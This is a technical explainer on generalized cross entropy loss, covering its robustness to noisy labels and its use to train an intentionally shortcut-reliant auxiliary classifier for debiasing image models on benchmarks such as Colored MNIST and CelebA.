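# Generalized cross entropy loss: training a deliberately biased model and using it to debias another

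## Shortcuts in training data and the idea of a deliberately biased model

Generalized cross entropy (GCE) is a loss function for training neural networks that sort inputs into classes. Zhilu Zhang and Mert Sabuncu published it in 2018 to protect against wrong labels in training data. In *Learning from Failure*, Nam, Cha and colleagues (2020) used GCE to train one network to rely as heavily as possible on a misleading pattern in the data, and used that network's mistakes to train a second network that relies on the pattern less. Researchers call this debiasing. "Bias" here means the misleading pattern, and it overlaps with the everyday sense of the word only when the pattern involves something like gender.

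### Scores, probabilities and the loss

A classifier for handwritten digits takes an image and outputs ten scores, one per digit. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of the results, so the outputs are positive and add up to one. With three classes and scores of 2, 1 and 0, softmax gives roughly 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

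Each training image has a label, and the target probability, p_y, is the probability the network assigns to that label. Cross entropy (CE), the standard loss for classification, is −log p_y. It is zero when p_y is 1 and grows without limit as p_y approaches zero. In the three-class example, p_y is 0.67 if the label is the first class, which gives a loss of about 0.4, and 0.09 if it is the third, which gives a loss of about 2.4.

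Training lowers the loss in many small steps. The gradient is a list of slopes, one for each weight in the network, giving the rate at which the loss rises as that weight increases. Each step moves every weight slightly in the direction opposite to its slope. To take a step, the computer draws a batch of images (256 in the experiments of Nam and colleagues) and adds up their gradients. Every image in the batch therefore contributes to the step, and multiplying an image's loss by some factor multiplies its contribution by the same factor. Many debiasing methods consist of little more than choosing these factors.

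### When a low loss hides the wrong rule

A network can reach a low loss by learning a rule that its designers didn't intend. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, call such rules shortcuts if they do well on standard benchmarks but fail under harder test conditions. One of their examples is a classifier that recognises cows on grassland but misses them on a beach, because grass predicted "cow" well enough in training. Another classifier detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did much worse on scans from new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan, and combined that with the hospital's pneumonia rate.

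Geirhos and colleagues also trained a small fully connected network on a toy task, telling stars from moons. The stars were always at the top right or bottom left of the image, and the moons were in the other two corners. The network did very well on new images with the same layout, but its accuracy fell to that of random guessing when the shapes could appear anywhere, because it had learned their positions. At least three rules fit the original data: shape, position, and the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller). A test set drawn in the same way as the training set cannot show which rule the network learned, however large it is.

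Collecting more data of the same kind does not remove the problem, because the extra images repeat the pattern. Researchers also do not fully understand what happens inside the network. *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (2025) finds that shortcut learning occurs throughout the network rather than in particular layers. Shallow layers mostly encode the misleading feature, while deep layers mostly lose the useful one.

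### Coloured digits

The standard example is a set of handwritten digits with colour added. Suppose 99% of the zeros are red, 99% of the ones are green, and so on through ten digits and ten colours, while the remaining 1% of each digit is spread over the other nine colours. If the classifier is meant to predict the digit, then the digit is the target attribute. Colour is the bias attribute, which goes with the label in most training examples but does not define it. The link between the two is a spurious correlation, meaning that it holds in the training data but not in general.

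A red zero is a bias-aligned sample, because a rule that uses only colour classifies it correctly. A green zero is a bias-conflicting sample, because the same rule classifies it as a one. Nam and colleagues formally define a dataset as biased when knowing the bias attribute leaves almost no uncertainty about the label and some unintended rule can determine that attribute from the input. Some papers use "intrinsic attribute" for the target attribute.

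The colour rule is right on 99% of the training images, and equally often on a test set drawn the same way. Exposing it requires an unbiased test set, in which target and bias attributes are uncorrelated. Nam and colleagues construct theirs with the same number of images for each of the 100 combinations of digit and colour. The colour rule gets ten of these combinations right, so its accuracy drops to 10%. Removing the bias-aligned images gives a stricter, bias-conflicting test set, on which the colour rule's accuracy is zero.

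An ordinary network trained on biased data relies partly on the shortcut and partly on the intended feature. When Nam and colleagues trained one with cross entropy on digits that were 99% bias-aligned, it reached 50.34% accuracy on the unbiased test set. The same kind of network reached 96.41% after training on digits whose colours carried no information. The first network was much less accurate, but it had still learned something about shape, so it did not rely on colour alone.

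Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023) stress in the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* that people decide which attribute is the target and which is the bias when they choose the task. Nothing in the images makes shape the target and colour the bias. For someone who wants to sort the same images by colour, the digit is the bias attribute.

### The benchmark datasets

Five image datasets recur in this literature.

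| Dataset | Target attribute | Bias attribute | Training images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | digit | colour | 60,000 |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | object | type of image damage | 50,000 |
| CelebA | hair colour | gender | 162,770 |
| BFFHQ | age group | gender | 19,200 |
| BAR | action | place | 1,941 |

Colored MNIST implements the coloured-digit example. Nam and colleagues drew ten colours at random and let the shade vary slightly around each, with 95%, 98%, 99% or 99.5% of the images bias-aligned. Other groups built their own versions. *Revisiting the Importance of Amplifying Bias for Debiasing* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2022) uses 54,509 bias-aligned and 491 bias-conflicting digits for its 1% setting. Some versions colour the background instead of the digit. These differences make accuracies from different papers hard to compare, even under the same dataset name.

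Corrupted CIFAR-10 consists of small photographs of ten kinds of object, with each kind paired with one type of damage, such as fog, frost, pixelation or JPEG artefacts. It is a much harder test. With 99% bias-aligned images, the cross-entropy network of Nam and colleagues reached 22.72% accuracy on the unbiased test set, against 80.00% for a network trained on data without the correlation. Nam and colleagues made two versions with different lists of damage types. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Debiased Representation via Disentangled Feature Augmentation*, made a third by picking ten types at random from the twenty in those lists.

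CelebA, a collection of face photographs annotated with 40 attributes, has a naturally occurring correlation between blond hair and being a woman. The correlation is strong enough that networks use gender as a cue for hair colour. Because the four combinations of hair colour and gender differ in size, Nam and colleagues compute the accuracy for each and average the four. They also run a second task on the same photographs, predicting heavy make-up.

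BFFHQ (Biased FFHQ) is a selection of face photographs in which most of the young people (aged 10 to 29) are women and most of the old people (40 to 59) are men. The version with 1% exceptions has 192 of them among 19,200 images, and the 0.5% version has only 96. With two classes, half of a balanced test set would be bias-aligned, so a classifier that used only gender would still score 50%. Lee and colleagues therefore test only on young men and old women.

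BAR (Biased Action Recognition) pairs six actions with their usual places: climbing with rock walls, diving with underwater scenes, fishing with the water's surface, racing with paved tracks, throwing with playing fields and pole vaulting with the sky. Nam and colleagues gathered the photographs from existing collections and web searches, and paid crowd workers to judge whether the usual place was visible. They put images showing the usual place in the training set and the other 654 in an evaluation set. Lee and colleagues pointed out in 2022 that this leaves the original training set without bias-conflicting samples, and they made two new versions, with 14 and 85 such samples alongside 1,761 typical images. Any gain on the original BAR has to come from giving more weight to images that are merely harder than the rest, since its training set has no bias-conflicting samples to find.

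### Why train a biased model on purpose

In a training set of 60,000 coloured digits, suppose 600 have an unusual colour for their digit. Relying on colour raises the loss only on those 600 images. An easy fix would be to multiply the loss on each of them by 99, so that as a group they count as much as the other 59,400, but this requires knowing which images they are. The labels don't identify them because they record only the digit, and in a real dataset people may not even have noticed the pattern.

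A network that classifies by colour alone is right on the 59,400 bias-aligned images and wrong on the 600 others, so its errors are a list of the exceptions. This is the reason for training a biased model, an auxiliary network that won't be deployed. The debiased model, the network intended for use, then trains with more weight on the examples that the biased model gets wrong.

A simple way to reweight examples using a biased model predates the use of GCE. *Don't Take the Easy Way Out* (Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer, 2019) includes a baseline that weights each example by one minus the probability that the biased model gives to the correct label. If that probability is 0.99 for a red zero and 0.02 for a green zero, their weights are 0.01 and 0.98.

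The scheme fails if the training data contain no exceptions to the shortcut. When colour and digit match in every training image, both rules fit perfectly, and, as Mucsányi and colleagues explain, it is impossible to tell from the data alone which one the user wants. The biased model's errors also have to be concentrated on a few examples. Clark and colleagues found that they were not in a language task with three possible answers, where they had added a marker that indicated the correct answer only 3% of the time. The marker was useful mainly for ruling out one answer, so the biased model gave the correct answer a probability of about 50% on almost every example. As a result, the examples received nearly equal weights and reweighting performed poorly.

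### Three ways to obtain a biased model

If every digit has a bias label recording its colour, one can train a network to predict colour directly. *Learning Not to Learn* (2018) trains a colour-predicting network on the same features as the digit classifier, as part of a method for reducing the effect of colour. With such labels, though, a biased model is hardly needed to find the exceptions, because a script can compare each digit with its colour. Group DRO, a training method that minimises the loss of the worst-off group, uses the labels to define its groups and needs no second network. Bias labels are laborious to produce because annotators have to know what the bias is and then mark it on every image. The BAR dataset has none, so the 2022 paper by Lee and colleagues reports no BAR results for the two methods that depend on them.

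A designer who knows what kind of bias to expect can build a restricted model, a network that can use little other than that bias. One way is to withhold part of the input. For questions about pictures, Clark and colleagues gave their biased model only the type of question, so it could learn that "2" is a common answer to "How many...?" but had no access to the picture. For judging whether one sentence follows from another, they gave the model only features of the words the two sentences share.

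In image recognition, the restriction can come from the network's architecture. *Learning De-biased Representations with Biased Representations* (2019), which introduced the method ReBias, uses networks with small receptive fields, in which each internal unit processes only a small patch of the image. Such a network can pick up texture but not overall shape. For video, ReBias uses a network that handles still frames and cannot follow motion. For digits, Mucsányi and colleagues describe a ReBias model whose filters cover only one pixel at a time. Its accuracy on the unbiased test set was 10%, the same as that of the colour rule.

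This approach depends on the designer guessing the bias correctly. In a 2022 comparison by Lee and colleagues, with 1% bias-conflicting samples, ReBias reached 82.78% on Colored MNIST, ahead of the GCE-based method of Nam and colleagues at 76.81% and ordinary training at 51.14%. Part of that lead may come from the architecture, since ReBias used a convolutional network there and the other methods used a simpler one. On BFFHQ, where the bias is gender and not colour or texture, ReBias scored 60.68%, no better than ordinary training at 60.96%, while the GCE-based method scored 69.24%.

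With the generalized cross entropy (GCE) loss, (1 − p_y^q)/q, the biased model can have the same architecture as the debiased one, sees the whole image and needs no bias labels. Only the loss differs, and it gives relatively more weight to examples whose target probability is already high. If the network learns colour before shape, those are the bias-aligned samples. As an alternative to changing the loss, Mucsányi and colleagues mention stopping ordinary training after an epoch or two, when the network has had time to learn only the easiest cue.

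Both variants are still in use. *EMO-Debias* (2025), which compares methods for reducing gender bias in speech emotion recognition, trains its biased models with GCE at q = 0.7. *Dual-Branch Cross-Projection Debiasing through Diffusion-based Disentanglement* (2026) trains a biased classifier with plain cross entropy and searches its most confident predictions for misleading cues.

*Learning from Failure* replaces the labels and the tailored design with the assumption that the bias attribute is easier to learn than the target attribute. Nam and colleagues describe this as a yes-or-no kind of knowledge, which takes far less work to obtain than annotating every image. The assumption is false if, for example, colour is the target and digit shape is the bias. A GCE-trained network still learns colour first, but colour is now the right answer, so the network's mistakes no longer identify the images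 that go against the bias. Mucsányi and colleagues note that the method fails in this reversed setting.

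## The loss and its robustness to wrong labels

GCE began as a remedy for wrong labels, or label noise. Crowd workers make mistakes, and labels gathered automatically from the web are often unreliable. A large network can memorise even completely random labels, so it can reach a low training loss despite the wrong ones. But it learns the mistakes too, and then does worse on new images. Zhang and Sabuncu (2018) tried to prevent this by changing only the loss, in *Generalized Cross Entropy Loss for Training Deep Neural Networks with Noisy Labels*. They started from an existing loss that tolerates noise in theory but is very hard to train with.

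### Symmetric losses

The simplest kind of label noise is uniform. With probability η, the noise rate, a label changes to one of the other classes, each equally likely. With ten classes and η = 0.4, a photograph of a cat has a 60% chance of keeping its label and about a 4.4% chance of getting each of the other nine, such as "dog" or "truck".

Ghosh, Kumar and Sastry (2017) proved in *Robust Loss Functions under Label Noise for Deep Neural Networks* that symmetric losses tolerate uniform label noise. A loss is symmetric if its values for an image, computed with each class in turn as the label, add up to the same constant, S, whatever probabilities the network outputs.

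The proof is short. Suppose there are c classes and the loss on the correct label is L. The losses on the c − 1 wrong labels then add up to S − L, so the expected loss under noise is

(1 − η)L + η(S − L)/(c − 1) = ηS/(c − 1) + (1 − ηc/(c − 1))L.

Noise multiplies L by a factor that is the same for every image and network, and adds a constant. If the factor is positive, the networks that minimize the expected loss on correct labels are the same ones that minimize it on noisy labels. The factor is positive as long as η is below (c − 1)/c, which is 90% for ten classes. At exactly 90%, all ten labels are equally likely for every image, so a network can learn nothing from them.

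Mean absolute error (MAE) is symmetric. It adds up the absolute differences between the network's probabilities and the ideal output, which is 1 for the label and 0 for every other class. The label contributes 1 − p_y and the other classes together contribute the same amount, so the total is 2(1 − p_y). Dropping the factor of two, which doesn't affect the argument, leaves a loss of 1 − p_y. With ten classes, the losses for all the possible labels add up to 10 − 1 = 9, because the probabilities add up to one. At 40% noise the expected loss is then 0.4 + 0.56L, where L is the loss on the correct label.

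Cross entropy is not symmetric. If the network gives each of ten classes a probability of 0.1, the cross entropies for the ten possible labels add up to 23.0. If it gives one class 0.99 and splits the rest equally, they add up to 61.2, and the total grows without limit as the network becomes more certain. When labels are noisy, cross entropy therefore penalises a network for being confident even when it is right.

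Ghosh and colleagues trained networks on handwritten digits with 60% uniform label noise. The network trained with CE reached 58.88% accuracy on correctly labelled test images, and the one trained with MAE reached 97.99%. With correct training labels, both losses gave accuracies above 99%.

But the theorem concerns the expected loss over unlimited data. On a finite training set, a network that memorises every label, including the wrong ones, brings both CE and MAE down to zero. Ghosh and colleagues extend their result to finite samples, but only when the sample is large relative to the complexity of the classifier, and big networks are complex enough to fit random labels. Symmetry alone therefore can't explain why networks trained with MAE fit so few wrong labels in practice, and the rest of the explanation has to come from the gradients.

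### Why mean absolute error trains badly

Ghosh and colleagues had warned that training with MAE would be slow. Zhang and Sabuncu compared MAE with CE on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, with 500 correctly labeled training images per class. With CE, a standard image network reached 39.92% test accuracy after seven epochs, or passes through the training data. With MAE, its highest accuracy in 2,000 epochs was 38.29%.

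Zhang and Sabuncu's explanation starts from the gradient. The gradient of CE is −(1/p_y)∇p_y, where ∇p_y is the gradient of the target probability, and the gradient of 1 − p_y is −∇p_y. The factor 1/p_y is large when the network gives the label a low probability, so CE gives more weight to difficult examples. This helps when the labels are correct but hurts when they are wrong. MAE lacks the factor, and they concluded that it treats all examples equally.

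*IMAE for Noise-Robust Learning* (Wang, Hua and colleagues, 2019) pointed out that this conclusion is wrong, because ∇p_y itself depends on p_y. Under softmax, a small increase in the label's score raises p_y by p_y(1 − p_y) times that increase. The slope of CE with respect to the score therefore has size 1 − p_y, and the slope of MAE has size p_y(1 − p_y). MAE gives the most weight to examples with p_y near 0.5 and hardly any to those with p_y near zero.

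At the start of training on 100 classes, a typical target probability is about 0.01. The slope of MAE is then 0.0099, a hundred times smaller than that of CE. With ten classes it is only ten times smaller, which fits the observation that MAE does much worse on CIFAR-100 than on CIFAR-10. In *Enhancing Noise-Robust Losses for Large-Scale Noisy Data Learning*, Staats, Thamm and Rosenow (2023) attribute the poor fit of several robust losses to the same problem, since an untrained network's outputs hardly overlap with the region where these losses have a usable gradient. They add a fixed number, which depends on the number of classes, to the score of the labelled class. With this change the losses work even on WebVision, which has more than a million web images in 1,000 classes.

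Multiplying MAE by a large constant does not help, as Wang and colleagues found when they tried it. They blame the ratios between examples, arguing that MAE's weights vary too little for informative examples to stand out. Their own loss, IMAE, weights each example by e raised to the power of 8p_y(1 − p_y). They tested it on CIFAR-10 with 40% wrong labels:

| Loss | Correct training labels fitted | Wrong training labels fitted | Test accuracy |
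|---|---|---|---|
| Cross entropy | 96.2% | 75.0% | 63.3% |
| MAE | 74.3% | 8.1% | 66.9% |
| IMAE | 93.1% | 6.5% | 81.5% |

The result is also compatible with the account of Staats and colleagues, since the IMAE weight never falls to zero. An example with a target probability near zero still gets about a seventh of the maximum weight. IMAE is not symmetric and has no upper limit, so a loss can resist wrong labels in practice without meeting the condition of Ghosh and colleagues.

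### From mean absolute error to GCE

Zhang and Sabuncu wanted a loss between the two extremes, and chose

(1 − p_y^q)/q, with q greater than 0 and at most 1.

The loss is the negative of the Box–Cox transformation, (x^q − 1)/q, which George Box and David Cox introduced in 1964. Zhang and Sabuncu call their loss L_q, taking the name from earlier statistical work that maximised the same quantity to generalise maximum likelihood.

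At q = 1 the formula is 1 − p_y, or MAE. At q = 0 it would be zero divided by zero, so we take the limit as q → 0. For small q, p_y^q = e^(q log p_y) is 1 + q log p_y, plus an error proportional to q². Subtracting this from 1 and dividing by q gives −log p_y, which is cross entropy, plus an error proportional to q that disappears in the limit. Some later papers swap the two cases, giving MAE for q → 0 and cross entropy for q = 1.

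For any q above zero, the GCE loss is at most 1/q, which is 1.43 at q = 0.7. If the model assigns the labeled class a probability of 0.01, the loss is 4.61 under CE, 1.37 under GCE with q = 0.7, and 0.99 under MAE.

The gradient shows the compromise most clearly. The derivative of (1 − p_y^q)/q with respect to p_y is −p_y^(q−1), so the gradient of GCE is −p_y^(q−1)∇p_y, which is p_y^q times the gradient of CE. Training with GCE is therefore like training with CE while weighting each example by p_y^q, recalculated at every step. The table gives the size of the slope with respect to the label's score.

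| Target probability | Cross entropy | GCE, q = 0.7 | MAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.039 | 0.0099 |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.18 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.093 | 0.09 |

When the target probability falls from 0.5 to 0.01, the slope of CE doubles, while the slope of GCE shrinks to about an eighth of its value and the slope of MAE to a twenty-fifth. Once a network has learned something about the classes, wrong labels tend to have low target probabilities, so GCE reduces their influence. At a probability of 0.01, GCE still gives a hard example about four times as much weight as MAE does, which makes it easier to train with. On biased data, the same weighting favours examples that fit the shortcut.

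### What the theory guarantees

With q below 1, GCE is only approximately symmetric. Its sum over all classes ranges from (c − c^(1−q))/q, when the network gives every class the same probability, to (c − 1)/q, when it gives one class probability 1. For ten classes, the sum ranges from 11.4 to 12.9 at q = 0.7 and from 20.6 to 90 at q = 0.1.

Zhang and Sabuncu use this range to limit the damage from uniform noise. Take a classifier with the lowest expected GCE on noisy labels, and compute its expected GCE on correct ones. It exceeds the lowest possible value by at most

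η(c^(1−q) − 1) / (q(c − 1 − ηc)).

The derivation is the same as for symmetric losses, except that the loss summed over all classes can now vary by up to (c^(1−q) − 1)/q. This variation can lower a classifier's loss on noisy labels by up to η/(c − 1) times that amount. Dividing this maximum by 1 − ηc/(c − 1) gives the limit on the difference in loss on correct labels. Zhang and Sabuncu call this limit A and write it with a minus sign because they subtract in the opposite order.

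For ten classes, 40% noise and q = 0.7, the numerator is 0.4 × (10^0.3 − 1), or 0.398, and the denominator is 0.7 × 5 = 3.5, so the excess is at most 0.11 (A ≈ −0.11). At q = 0.1, the bound is 5.6 (A ≈ −5.6). A classifier that gives all ten classes equal probability has a loss of 1.14 at q = 0.7 and 2.06 at q = 0.1. The guarantee at q = 0.7 rules out anything close to uniform guessing, but the one at q = 0.1 is so loose that even uniform guessing satisfies it.

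These limits apply to the loss, but users care about the share of images that the classifier gets wrong. *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory* (Zhong, 2025) relates the two with inequalities called consistency bounds. Suppose that a classifier can represent any function and that its expected loss is within ε of the lowest possible. Its error rate then exceeds the lowest possible by at most √(2ε) for CE, √(2c^q ε) for GCE and cε for MAE. For classifiers that can't represent every function, the bounds contain an extra term called the minimizability gap. This is the lowest expected loss that a single classifier can achieve, minus the expected loss if one could pick the best classifier separately for each input.

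For small ε, the MAE bound shrinks fastest, but it also grows fastest with the number of classes. Zhong gives this and the difficulty of optimising MAE as reasons why MAE did clearly worse than CE and GCE on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

The guarantees are too loose to explain the measured accuracies. Putting the excess of 0.11 into Zhong's formula for ten classes and q = 0.7 gives about 1.07, which guarantees nothing because an error rate cannot exceed 1. The exact bound, which the formula simplifies, still allows an error rate about 72 percentage points above the best possible. The evidence that GCE is robust to label noise is therefore mainly experimental.

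### Truncated GCE

GCE reduces the influence of improbable labels without removing it. Zhang and Sabuncu also propose a truncated version, in which the loss is fixed at (1 − k^q)/q whenever the label's predicted probability is at or below a threshold k. A constant loss has no gradient, so the network learns nothing from those examples. They set k = 0.5, which restricts learning to labels to which the network already assigns a probability above 0.5.

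This rule would discard nearly every image if used from the start, since an untrained network with ten classes gives each label a probability of about 0.1. Zhang and Sabuncu therefore first train with ordinary GCE on all the images, for 40 epochs on CIFAR-10 and 80 on CIFAR-100. After that, they prune every ten epochs. They compute the target probability of every training image, including those discarded earlier, using the network from the epoch with the best validation accuracy, and continue training only on the images that reach the threshold. A discarded image can therefore return if its target probability has risen.

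Pruning and training lower the same objective. Each image has a weight w between 0 and 1 and contributes w × (GCE loss − (1 − k^q)/q). With q = 0.7 and k = 0.5, the subtracted value is 0.55. Keeping an image lowers the objective if its loss is below 0.55 and raises it otherwise, so the best weights are 1 for images with a target probability above 0.5 and 0 for the rest. Alternately updating the image weights and the network would find the global minimum if the loss were convex in the network's parameters. For a deep network, Zhang and Sabuncu expect only a local minimum.

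They also justify truncation by its effect on the loss summed over all classes. With ten classes and q = 0.7, truncation shrinks the range of this sum from 1.42 to 0.55. But this is almost entirely a change of scale, because the largest possible loss for a single class falls in the same proportion, from 1.43 to 0.55. The benefit more plausibly comes from excluding some examples from training.

### Experiments with uniform noise

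To choose q, Zhang and Sabuncu trained ResNet-34, a standard 34-layer image network, on CIFAR-10 with several values of q and label noise rates of 0, 20% and 60%. When all labels were correct, raising q slowed training and lowered accuracy. When some were wrong, the network trained with CE first learned useful patterns and then overfitted strongly. A higher q delayed the overfitting and improved accuracy. At 20% noise and q = 0.8, the network did not overfit. The q needed to prevent overfitting rose with the noise rate.

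They saw no overfitting with q = 0.7 at noise rates up to 50%, so they chose it as a compromise between speed and robustness and used it in all their other experiments. This value therefore comes from trials with randomly wrong labels on one dataset. Those trials did not involve shortcuts, but *EMO-Debias* uses the same value for its biased models.

For the main comparison, Zhang and Sabuncu corrupted the training labels and held back 10% of the training data, also with noisy labels, as a validation set. The test labels stayed correct. They ran each experiment five times and reported test accuracy at the epoch with the best validation accuracy. At 40% uniform noise the averages were:

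| Loss | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Cross entropy | 81.88% | 48.20% |
| MAE | 67.00% | 9.03% |
| GCE, q = 0.7 | 87.13% | 61.77% |
| Truncated GCE, q = 0.7, k = 0.5 | 87.62% | 62.64% |

GCE gained about 5 points over CE on CIFAR-10 and almost 14 on CIFAR-100, while truncation added less than one point on either. GCE also beat forward correction, a method that adjusts CE using a table of how often each class is mislabeled as each other class. Even with the true table, forward correction reached only 85.07% on CIFAR-10 and 54.65% on CIFAR-100.

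The average target probability on CIFAR-10 supports the gradient explanation. For wrongly labelled images, it stayed low at first with CE and then grew quickly as the network began to overfit, while it stayed much lower with GCE.

Reporting accuracy from the best epoch overstates the robustness of a loss that only delays overfitting. Zhang and Sabuncu ran another experiment on CIFAR-10 at 40% noise, with a shallow network and no random cropping or flipping of the images, and this time reported accuracy after the last of 100 epochs. GCE reached 64.79%, slightly above CE at 62.38% and well below MAE at 74.31%. Truncated GCE reached 79.12%. According to them, the network trained with plain GCE had started to overfit long before the last epoch, so a network can still memorise wrong labels under GCE if it trains for long enough.

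Newer comparisons are also less favourable to plain GCE. Lemire Paquin, Chaib-Draa and Giguère (2026), in *Symmetrization of Loss Functions for Robust Training of Neural Networks*, trained an eight-layer network on CIFAR-10 for 120 epochs. At 40% uniform noise, GCE reached 74.28% accuracy, between CE at 69.69% and MAE at 84.33%. On CIFAR-100, GCE reached 56.42% when the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, fell gradually, and 64.09% when the rate stayed constant until near the end. On a 50-class part of WebVision, where the wrong labels are real, GCE scored 59.44% and CE 61.20%. The advantage of GCE depends on the network, the training schedule and the stopping point, and it can disappear on real noise.

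### Two repairs

Lemire Paquin and colleagues restore exact symmetry by subtracting the average loss over all classes from the loss for each class, so that the losses always sum to zero. Applying this to GCE gives symmetrised GCE, which is equivalent to MAE at q = 1 and tends to the average of all the scores minus the label's score as q goes to 0. This linear function is a multi-class version of the "unhinged" loss, which Zhang and Sabuncu had equated with MAE. It has no lower limit, so Lemire Paquin and colleagues have to normalise the scores to prevent numerical overflow.

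In experiments with 40% uniform label noise, symmetrised GCE raised accuracy from 74.28% to 87.58% on CIFAR-10 and from 56.42% to 63.48% on CIFAR-100. It reached 74.04% on the WebVision subset.

Bondugula, Mazuelas and colleagues (2026), in *Minimax Generalized Cross-Entropy*, address the difficulty of training. As a function of the scores, CE is convex, meaning bowl-shaped, with no flat stretches away from the minimum. GCE combined with softmax is not convex and flattens out where the label's score is very low. Bondugula and colleagues keep the GCE formula and replace softmax. Their classifier adds a common shift to all the scores of an image and gives each class the probability (1 + q(score + shift))^(1/q), or zero if the bracket is negative. A short numerical search finds the shift that makes the probabilities add up to one. As q goes to 0, the rule turns back into softmax. (Their paper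 uses β = 1/q, so its β = 1.4 corresponds to q ≈ 0.7.)

The rule is called "minimax" because it comes from a worst-case calculation. Bondugula and colleagues consider all data distributions consistent with average features of the training set, and look for the classifier with the lowest worst-case expected loss over them. The resulting loss is convex in the scores, but not in all the weights of a deep network. If the true distribution is among those considered, the minimised value is an upper limit on the error rate of a classifier that picks labels at random according to its predicted probabilities.

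With q selected separately for each method, minimax GCE's gains in accuracy were modest. At 40% noise on CIFAR-100, it reached 52.65%, compared with 51.37% for ordinary GCE and 42.32% for CE. Ordinary GCE was slightly ahead on CIFAR-10, at 83.80% against 83.49%, and led by about one point on a dataset of clothing images. The probabilities improved more than the accuracy did. On CIFAR-100 at 40% noise, the calibration error, which measures how far stated probabilities are from actual frequencies, fell from 37.16% to 23.54%.

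Their comparison also includes a convex version of MAE, which reached 62.17% on CIFAR-100 with correct labels. MAE with softmax reached 16.74% in experiments by Lemire Paquin and colleagues. The set-ups differ, but the gap is so wide that the difficulty in training probably comes more from combining MAE with softmax than from MAE itself.

### Wrong labels that follow a pattern

Real labelling errors are seldom uniform, since people confuse some classes much more often than others. Zhang and Sabuncu imitated this on CIFAR-10 with class-dependent noise. They relabelled a share of the trucks as automobiles, birds as airplanes and deer as horses, and swapped labels between cats and dogs. Here GCE lost its advantage as the noise rate rose:

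| Noise rate in the affected classes | Cross entropy | GCE | Truncated GCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90.69% | 90.91% | 90.43% |
| 20% | 88.59% | 89.33% | 89.45% |
| 30% | 86.14% | 85.45% | 87.10% |
| 40% | 80.11% | 76.74% | 82.28% |

Only five of the ten classes receive wrong labels in this design, so a 40% noise rate corrupts 20% of the training set. GCE's accuracy was 13 points lower here than the 89.83% it reached with 20% uniform noise, although the number of wrong labels was the same. For CE the difference was about 7 points. On CIFAR-100, however, where Zhang and Sabuncu moved labels to the next class in a fixed order, GCE stayed ahead of CE at 40% noise, with 47.22% against 42.74%.

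Ghosh and colleagues proved that a symmetric loss can also tolerate class-dependent noise, under stricter conditions. The correct label must remain more likely than any particular wrong one, and the best classifier must have zero loss on correct labels. The CIFAR-10 experiment meets the first condition, since a truck keeps its label 60% of the time. But exact symmetry did not help when Lemire Paquin and colleagues ran their own CIFAR-10 test with 40% class-dependent noise. Symmetrised GCE scored 75.39%, compared with 75.34% for GCE and 75.43% for CE.

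Zhang and Sabuncu suggest that the similarity of the paired classes is part of the reason. A network may become confident that a mislabelled truck is an automobile because the two look alike and many other trucks carry the same wrong label. They did not test this directly, and their plot of target probabilities covers only uniform noise, but the explanation is consistent with the gradient. GCE reduces an example's weight only when its target probability is low, and the network soon assigns a high probability to a label that follows a learnable pattern, even if the label is wrong. Truncation has the same weakness, because it keeps mislabelled examples whose target probability is above 0.5.

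## Why the loss makes a network rely on easy patterns

In noisy data, an image with a low target probability often has a wrong label, so it helps that GCE gives it little weight. In biased data, such an image can have the right label. A network that has learned to treat red as a sign of zero gives a low target probability to a correctly labelled red seven, and GCE reduces that image's influence as it would for a mislabelled zero. The results for mislabelled trucks on CIFAR-10 had already shown that GCE offers little protection against a wrong rule that is easy to learn, and Nam and colleagues used this weakness to train a biased model. For this to work well, the network has to learn the bias attribute first, and the loss then has to keep it from learning the target attribute.

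### Which attribute comes first

Nam and colleagues tested the order of learning by swapping the two attributes. They trained one network to predict the digit with colour as the bias, and another to predict the colour with the digit as the bias. They did the same with objects and image damage in Corrupted CIFAR-10. The table gives accuracy on the unbiased test set after training on biased data and on data without the correlation.

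| Target attribute | Bias attribute | Biased training data | Unbiased training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit | Colour | 50.34% | 96.41% |
| Colour | Digit | 99.97% | 100.0% |
| Object | Damage | 22.72% | 80.00% |
| Damage | Object | 98.34% | 99.62% |

The correlation is equally strong in both directions but does harm in only one. Nam and colleagues call a bias "malignant" if training on the biased data lowers accuracy on the unbiased test set, and "benign" if it doesn't. They argue that a bias is malignant when the bias attribute is easier to learn than the target attribute.

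The training losses support this. When colour was the bias, the loss on bias-aligned images quickly fell almost to zero. The loss on bias-conflicting images rose at first and began to fall only after that. The initial rise makes sense if the network is learning colour, because every step that strengthens "red means zero" lowers the probability it gives to "seven" when shown a red seven. When the digit was the bias, the two loss curves were almost indistinguishable.

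*Pseudo Bias-Balanced Learning for Debiased Chest X-ray Classification* (2022) found the same asymmetry in medical images. A network trained to detect pneumonia quickly learned which data source an X-ray came from, while a network trained to tell the sources apart showed almost no sign of learning about the patients' health.

Reviewers of the paper by Nam and colleagues objected to the terms "malignant" and "benign". One argued that the same bias could be malignant in one setting and benign in another, depending on the number of training images, the learning rate or the architecture. Another pointed out that the words mean "quickly learned" and "slowly learned". The claim that easier biases do harm also risks being circular, because it is true by definition if the only evidence that colour is easier than shape is the drop in accuracy. The loss curves help because they measure the speed of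 learning directly, but they don't explain why the network learns colour faster.

The share of exceptions matters too. In *Signal Is Harder To Learn Than Bias*, Vandenhirtz, Manduchi and colleagues (2023) trained networks on Colored MNIST with different shares of bias-conflicting images. With 1% of them, the method of Nam and colleagues reached 68.91% accuracy, compared with 59.41% for ordinary training. With 20%, it reached 70.18%, compared with 94.92% for ordinary training. Vandenhirtz and colleagues suspect that colour is no longer the easier attribute to learn at 20%, and they call for a theoretical definition of "ease of learning".

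### Why gradient descent takes the shortcut first

*Complexity Matters* (Qiu, Kuang and Goel, 2024) gives such a definition for an artificial task. Each input is a string of n values, all +1 or −1. The label is the product of c particular values, and the shortcut is the product of s others, with s smaller than c. The two products agree in a fraction λ of the examples. Gradient descent takes longer to learn products of more values, so c and s measure how difficult the label and the shortcut are to learn.

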